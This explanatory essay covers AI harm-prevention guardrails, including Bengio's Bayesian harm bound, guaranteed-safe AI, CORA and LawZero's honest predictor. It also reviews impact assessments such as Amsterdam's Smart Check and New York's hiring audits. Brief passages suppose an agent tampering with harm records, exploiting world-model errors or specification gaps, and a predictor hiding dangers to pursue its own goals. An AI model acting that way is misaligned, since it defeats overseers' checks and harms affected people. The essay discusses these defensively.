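Lindner and colleagues formalized a stricter rule in 2019, under which an agent may do nothing that causes harm. As *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines it, a plan is permissible if it satisfies this condition for every fact *p* that is true when the plan ends:

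> if p is bad, the plan did not cause p

The rule has received little attention. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviewed 60 papers and listed only these two works under "Do No Harm".

The rule gives no good answer when every option harms someone. Suppose an aircraft loses power over a town. It can land on a busy road or in a crowded park, or it can do nothing and crash into houses. If doing nothing counts as causing the crash, the rule forbids all three options and doesn't rank them. If doing nothing never counts as a cause, the rule permits only the crash into the houses. The paralysis argument leads to a similar result for people who go shopping. ETHAN's ranking gives an answer, but only because somebody decided beforehand which harms are worse.

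Harm that serves a good purpose is also a problem. According to *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), existing formal approaches either forbid surgery or require people to list it as an exception. An engineer listing exceptions would also have to include vaccination, dentistry and pulling a child roughly out of the path of a car, and could never be sure the list was complete.

Language models learn restraint in training, but this restraint may depend more on whether an action breaks a rule than on whether it causes harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested models in 264 scenarios in which obeying a stated rule harms somebody, and found that their restraint favored obeying the rule.

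### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proposed a guardrail that blocks an action if the probability of harm might be above a set limit. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows exactly how the world works. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions can let the others outvote the one who correctly expects harm, but always following the most worried member would let someone with an implausible theory block everything. The guardrail therefore follows the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

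The method starts with a set of candidate theories and a prior probability P(τ) for each theory τ (tau), which is its probability before any evidence. After the system observes data *D*, Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability:

> P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if theory τ is true. A theory that predicted the data well therefore gains probability, and the others lose it.

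The main result is a limit on the true probability of harm:

> P(H = 1 | x, τ\*, D) ≤ max P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), over all τ in the plausible set

Here *H* = 1 means that harm occurs, *x* is the situation together with the proposed action, and τ\* is the true theory. With the theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory is in the plausible set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The guardrail calculates the right-hand side and blocks the action if the result is above a limit *C*.

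The inequality holds for all actions at all times with probability at least 1 − δ (delta), if α is smaller than δ × P(τ\*). The less probable the true theory seemed at the start, the smaller α must be.

If the observations are independent draws from the same source, the true theory eventually becomes more probable than any other, so the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. But the bound is guaranteed to hold only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

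An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees. If the benefits software stops a payment and the claimant never appeals, the city may never learn that she was eligible. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, so a small enough α keeps it in the plausible set.

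### Three theories about missing payslips

Suppose the benefits software detects that many payslips are missing this month and proposes to stop those claimants' payments. Its three hypotheses were equally probable at the start. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that a stop hits an eligible claimant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimants have moved abroad | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
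| They have found better-paid jobs | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.020 |
| The mail room is behind with its scanning | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The city's limit is a 10% chance of harm. The products add up to an average risk of 7.2%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the stops. But if the mail room is behind, nine in ten of the stops would affect eligible claimants.

The rule for independent data picks the mail room theory, which has the highest product, and blocks the stops because the theory's 90% risk is far above the limit. The result of the other rule depends on α. At 0.1, the rule excludes the mail room theory, which has only 5% of the total probability. The highest remaining risk is 8%, so the guardrail allows the stops. At 0.01, the rule keeps the theory and the guardrail blocks the stops.

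For 95% confidence in the bound, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The city should therefore use 0.01 rather than 0.1, which would give less than 70% confidence.

Blocking the stops gives the city time to look for evidence. Suppose an employee searches the mail room and finds no backlog, and such a search would miss a real backlog only 2% of the time. The probability of the mail room theory then falls from 5% to about 0.1%, so the theory leaves the plausible set and the software may go ahead.

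### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and his co-authors tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The agent's goal is to get high payouts, but the machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the goal can conflict with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit can. Each lever has ten features that may be present or absent. The agent can see them but isn't told which ones raise the payout, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories about which ones do. A game ends after 25 pulls or an explosion, and the team ran 10,000 games.

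The guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50% chance of an explosion.

Each theory had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00005. At that setting, the guardrail would probably block nearly every pull. The experiment illustrates the trade-off well, but it doesn't show that a guardrail can be both useful and strongly guaranteed.

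### World model, specification and verifier

The Bayesian guardrail is one example of a broader approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
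- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

In the Bayesian guardrail, the weighted theories are the world model, the absence of harm is the specification, and the check against the bound is the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Standardized tests are at level 2, and strong guarantees start at level 8.

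The approach is most promising for narrow tasks. One proposed example is a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Its specification can be a list of forbidden sequences, which is much easier to write than a definition of harm. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on who follows it and how.

### What researchers have built since

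Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. One of the program's original goals was broad agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that it had canceled its plan to develop specialized AI for the task because general models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway.

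ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now starts with cybersecurity, where proofs already have a good record. In an earlier American project, testers attacked mathematically verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. But a secure connection is far easier to specify than the welfare of a benefit claimant. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that such methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

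Other researchers have built a guardrail with a more modest, statistical guarantee. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, designed it for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing, and might send money or share private photos by mistake. One model gives each proposed action a risk score. The developers take a set of actions that people have labeled harmful or harmless, and choose the highest cut-off score that satisfies:

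> (harmful actions at or below the cut-off + 1) / (all labeled actions + 1) ≤ risk budget

With 999 labeled actions and a risk limit of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine of the harmful ones. If a new action scores above the cut-off, a second model tells the agent to abort, reconsider or ask the user.

Feng and colleagues report that CORA met its risk target and balanced safety, helpfulness and interruptions better than other guardrails. The guarantee assumes that new actions resemble the labeled ones, and an update to a banking app could easily break that assumption. Feng and colleagues partly correct for this by giving more weight to labeled actions from the apps people use most. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the formula limits harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. If the agent proposes 1,000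 actions and carries out 500, ten harmful ones are 1% of what it proposes but 2% of what it does.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, is working on the model that predicts harm. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Such a guardrail would be useless if the predictor had goals of its own and hid dangers to achieve them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to train a predictor without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its predictions. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds if the system stayed silent. Their main theorem is:

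> probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favors any of them. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. The LawZero team expects *R* to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely by chance. The team expects C<sub>bad</sub> to be small because training doesn't reward such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

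### What the guarantees assume

The 2024 bound holds only if the true theory is among the candidates. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of a fair coin when the only candidate theories are that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. In the benefits office, payslips might be missing because a large employer has changed its file format. None of the three theories covers this, so the bound could be far too low.

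Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also recommend monitoring whether events match the model and switching to a simple backup system if they don't. This would work well for the city, whose backup could keep paying everyone. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This argument may hold for deliberate plots, but an AI can cause an accident without understanding anything about it.

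The guarantee also depends on specifying harm correctly. If the city records harm only when a claimant wins an appeal, the software may learn to classify stopping payments to people who never appeal as harmless. An agent could also tamper with the records. Until it does, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well. According to the 2024 paper, a small α keeps both theories in the plausible set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

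Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches also need a specification, and that AI can help people find mistakes in a draft. But they acknowledge that a specification may need to be very accurate when a capable system searches for the best action the specification allows, because the system may find gaps in it.

Computation is another obstacle, because a computer can easily check 1,024 theories about a slot machine, but a realistic set would be far too large. Bengio and his co-authors expect neural networks to estimate the posterior probabilities instead, and cite promising work on this. Their bound does not cover the networks' errors, and they list preventing an agent from learning to exploit those errors as an open problem. Better AI provers would make verification easier, but they can't show that the world model is right.

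### When no action is safe enough

A low limit blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. It can also block every option, as in the case of the aircraft over the town. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two kinds of limit. Suppose an absolute limit requires at least a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. If the best action has a 50% chance, the guardrail blocks everything. A relative limit would require 60% of the best action's chance, so the best action is always allowed. In this example, the minimum would be 30%. But when the best action has a 75% chance, the relative limit allows actions with a chance as low as 45%. A sensible compromise is to use the absolute limit and allow the best action when none meets it.

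Some guardrails account for the loss from doing nothing. The agent in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) acts only if the expected loss from acting is no greater than the loss from abstaining and the probability of harm is below a fixed limit. Because both conditions must hold, the agent can abstain even when acting has the lower expected loss.

A guardrail may also step in too late. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) notes that a guardrail can keep an agent safe only while a sequence of safe actions is still available. It should therefore turn an aircraft back while there is enough fuel to reach an airport.

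### Small permitted risks add up

In the slot machine experiment, even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per pull. If every pull has that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The general formula for *n* independent actions, each with a risk *p*, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Risk per action | Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm |
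|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 25 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 10% |

Errors in a world model add up in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a probability of at most ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this minimum falls to 37% after 1,000 steps.

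One remedy is to set a risk limit for the whole period and divide it among the actions. This works even if the risks are linked, because the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. For a 95% chance of a year without a wrongly stopped payment, the city would again need a limit of 5 in 10 million per decision. The software could seldom be that sure, so it would have to leave most decisions to stop a payment to caseworkers, who also make mistakes.

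Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes the proof easier, but the risk grows with every renewal.

The 2026 predictor has one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment. However, the safety argument assumes that an honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the overall limit. The argument also leaves out honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which can add up. Developers would still have to work out how low to set the limit for each answer, and lower it as more people use the system.

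## Do assessments prevent harm in practice?

Most companies do not report carrying out the impact assessments that could prevent harm. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, most of them large, in 11 industries. Only 28% reported any kind of AI impact assessment. About 7% reported assessing effects on human rights, and 5% reported an ethical impact assessment, the kind that UNESCO recommends.

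These figures measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A language model read annual reports, policies and other public documents, and recorded an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the results. A company that assesses its hiring software but doesn't publish the assessment would therefore be among the 72%, unless it corrected its result. The report acknowledges that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026), a summary from the same foundation, omits this caution and states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

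The true share is probably higher than 28%, but a published claim doesn't prove that an assessment was good. While 40% of companies reported that a board or committee oversees AI, only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees the systems themselves, and 9% reported controls against bias. Of the companies that reported controls against bias, 2% mentioned an outside audit.

### The pilots of UNESCO's questionnaire

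UNESCO tested its Ethical Impact Assessment in Latin America with GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university. A case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes pilots in three countries. In Colombia, Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, its chatbot for residents. In Peru, five public bodies assessed systems for agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, the private company Excelsis assessed a chatbot it uses for company data. Teams typically needed one or two half-day sessions.

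The team in Bogotá questioned how the chatbot handled residents' data and whether the city supervised it well enough. The main findings from Peru and Paraguay were about the questionnaire. Peru's agencies needed it to suit very different systems, and the pilot in Paraguay found gaps between the questionnaire and national rules.

Participants said the exercise had started conversations that their organizations had not been having, and several called it transformative. Their praise doesn't show that they changed their AI systems, and the published record doesn't describe any later changes. The only documented effect is that UNESCO is revising the questionnaire after participants asked for plainer language and an interactive online version.

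### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed nearly all the usual advice on responsible AI when it built software to screen welfare applications, but still had to abandon the software. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

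When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may refer it to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, which was meant to refer fewer people and choose them more accurately.

The software calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a high-scoring application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would decide, so a high score did not by itself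 lead to a rejection. The city also assessed the system's effects on data protection and human rights, and wrote instructions to stop staff from trusting it too much.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. The council's feedback led the city to reduce the number of variables and exclude age. The city went ahead even after the council called in March 2022 for an end to the experiment. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

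Before using the software on anyone, the city tested it on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications that it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| Share of people the model wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
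|---|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Among applicants it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose the measure in the first row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. By the third measure, the model would have seemed unfair to Dutch applicants. If applications from one group really need investigating more often, equalizing one measure generally makes another less equal.

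The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do before replacing people with software. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city's bias analysis didn't cover parents.

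In mid-2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. It mainly led to more investigations, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The extra investigations probably happened because the score needed for a flag was too low. Over half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. For example, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one in ten of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 women and 66 men, a difference that could easily be chance.

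The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. His decision put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using the software. The city estimated that the project cost about €535,000, including Deloitte's fee.

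Testing did prevent some harm. The first test kept a model with a strong bias against migrants out of use, and the pilot ended after 1,600 applications instead of running for several years. But the city's predictions before the pilot were badly wrong. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city wrote that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats nearly all groups more equally. After the pilot, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, who were also biased. If Smart Check is compared with screening by caseworkers, stopping it prevented needless investigations but may not have reduced discrimination.

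In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did not stop in time. The tax authority adopted a risk model with self-learning elements in 2013, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. A test like Amsterdam's could have exposed the problem early and limited the harm, if officials had been willing to act on the results. Such tests were not routine elsewhere either. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

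The two Dutch cases are hard to compare directly because the childcare benefits system also had unusually harsh penalties, which would have ruined some families even if the algorithm had been fair.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City requires a much narrower kind of assessment. Under its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023 according to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers may use certain hiring software only after a bias audit. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

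> impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although ordinary discrimination law would apply.

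*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so the others may not have broken the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. In the audits they found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers with bad results have the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

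A later, larger search was equally discouraging. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose that, in the example above, the software also rejected 50 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the software selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

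The city did little to enforce the law. New York State's comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's press release, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city promised improvements, but a later state audit of the city's own use of AI found a similar weakness. The city relies on its agencies' own reports of which AI tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026).

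Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system. Their answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels, each with its own requirements. At the two highest levels, for example, a person must make the final decision. After a government review, Canada also began to require departments to publish at least a summary of the expert review that riskier systems need.

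This is an advantage over UNESCO's questionnaire and New York's audits, which have no rule requiring action after a bad result. But it also gives departments a reason to choose answers that keep the score low. And the score measures how much a system could affect people, not whether the required safeguards worked.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

When an assessment works, nobody can identify the people it protected. If the benefits office adds a caseworker's check and wrongly stopped payments fall from 100 a year to 10, the other 90 claimants get their money, and neither they nor anyone else can tell that they would otherwise have lost it.

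Comparing organizations that do assessments with organizations that don't is also misleading. A city that volunteers for an assessment probably has more staff, better data and more cautious managers, so it would have done less harm even without one. The comparison can also make assessments look less effective than they are, because organizations that look for harm find more of it. Amsterdam has detailed figures on its software's bias, while Rotterdam had none when journalists asked, but the lack of figures did not make Rotterdam's system fairer.

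The company survey, the UNESCO pilots and the New York studies have no comparison group to show what the assessments changed. Amsterdam came closest by measuring its caseworkers first. But the model completely replaced their screening in the live pilot, so the city could not compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

A better study would use a lottery to decide which cities must start assessments this year and which must wait until next year. Independent reviewers would then check a random sample of claims in both groups. If assessments halved the rate of wrongly stopped payments from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, reviewers would need about 47,000 eligible claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the cities varied a lot. Studying more common harms, such as needless investigations, would be easier.

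Medicine has better evidence on a similar question. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% when the province promoted checklists in all its hospitals, a change that could have been due to chance. Both studies compared results before and after, so neither can establish whether checklists prevent deaths. A plausible explanation for the different results is that the eight hospitals helped their staff use the checklist properly, while some in Ontario only ticked the boxes. A required AI assessment could easily become the same kind of formality.

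### When assessment becomes paperwork

The most serious charge against assessments is that organizations complete them and then do what they had already planned. Critics can point to the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers (COA), which piloted GeoMatch, an algorithm that helps decide where in the country refugees will live. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, one report warned that some of the variables clearly related to ethnicity and created "a high risk of discrimination". The pilot went ahead anyway. The researchers Kinan Alajak and Koen Leurs found that education and work experience had little weight in the algorithm's estimates, while being Syrian, Somali or Kurdish made a difference.

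In that case somebody had found the hazard, so a longer questionnaire would not have helped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, made a related criticism of Smart Check. He said the city had used every responsible-AI tool available and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Amsterdam's elected council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years.

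Publishing assessments is the cheapest remedy, but its value depends on who reads them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study of New York's law that found job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. Even professional researchers struggled, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Publication worked much better in Amsterdam, where journalists discovered the bias against parents because the city gave them the model and ran their tests on data it could not legally release.

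Outside reviewers can find problems that an organization has missed or chosen to overlook, as the state's auditors did in New York. But they need access and a clear task. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules let the auditor decide many details, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore look for an auditor with an undemanding method. Outside approval doesn't guarantee much either, since Deloitte approved Smart Check.

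The people affected by a system may be better judges of some risks. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions, which recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. Of the bodies Amsterdam consulted about Smart Check, only the Participation Council is known to have rejected it, and the pilot supported its fears. This is a single case, and de Koning thought the whole council would never have supported the idea, whatever the city did. Still, its members asked whether the city should score applicants at all, a question the experts' bias tests could not answer. They also wanted the city to address what they considered the real problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living.

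These remedies achieve little unless someone is able and willing to refuse the project. The Participation Council could only advise. Smart Check ended because the official in charge had the power to stop it and expected to be criticized if he didn't. The team also knew from the start that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. A benefits office could make refusal more reliable by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the project's budget or deadline, and by requiring written reasons for overriding a warning.

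### When prevention fails

Even a careful assessment will miss some harms. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that preventing all discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because one can only really identify it after it has happened. Paragraph 50 of UNESCO's Recommendation, which UNESCO quotes as the basis for its questionnaire, allows for this by saying that assessments should also identify "redressal and monitoring measures".

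An organization has to keep measuring what its system does to people, because test results may not last. Smart Check's bias reversed between the test and the pilot. The benefits office could re-examine a random sample of stopped payments every month, including those that nobody has appealed. It should also compare results for groups beyond those it corrected the model for, since correcting one bias can worsen another.

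Staff and claimants need an easy way to report mistakes, including those that a caseworker catches in time. Few companies seem to have one for AI. According to Fowler, only 2% said they had a complaints mechanism for workers harmed by AI. Such a mechanism is also of little use to people who don't know that an AI system was involved, and job applicants in New York often don't know.

Incident reports are more useful if organizations share them. Suppose 20 cities use the same benefits software, each with 100,000 eligible claimants, and a fault affects one claimant in 100,000 a year. Each city sees about one case a year and may dismiss it as a fluke, but anyone who reads all 20 cities' reports will probably notice the pattern. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents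 include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but many smaller mistakes would not qualify.

An organization can switch off a harmful system quickly only if it has something to use instead. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers, but a city that had dismissed most of them would have to choose between harmful software and making no decisions at all. Keeping a workable substitute therefore helps prevent harm. The substitute also needs checking. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

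Redress should give victims what they were entitled to, along with compensation for what followed, such as late fees or a lost home. The organization should also look for other victims. If one claimant wins an appeal because the software misread her employer's payslips, the city should review everyone with the same employer, without waiting for them to appeal. The organization should also correct its records. If the supplier retrains the software on a file that still lists the claimant as ineligible, the next version may repeat the mistake.
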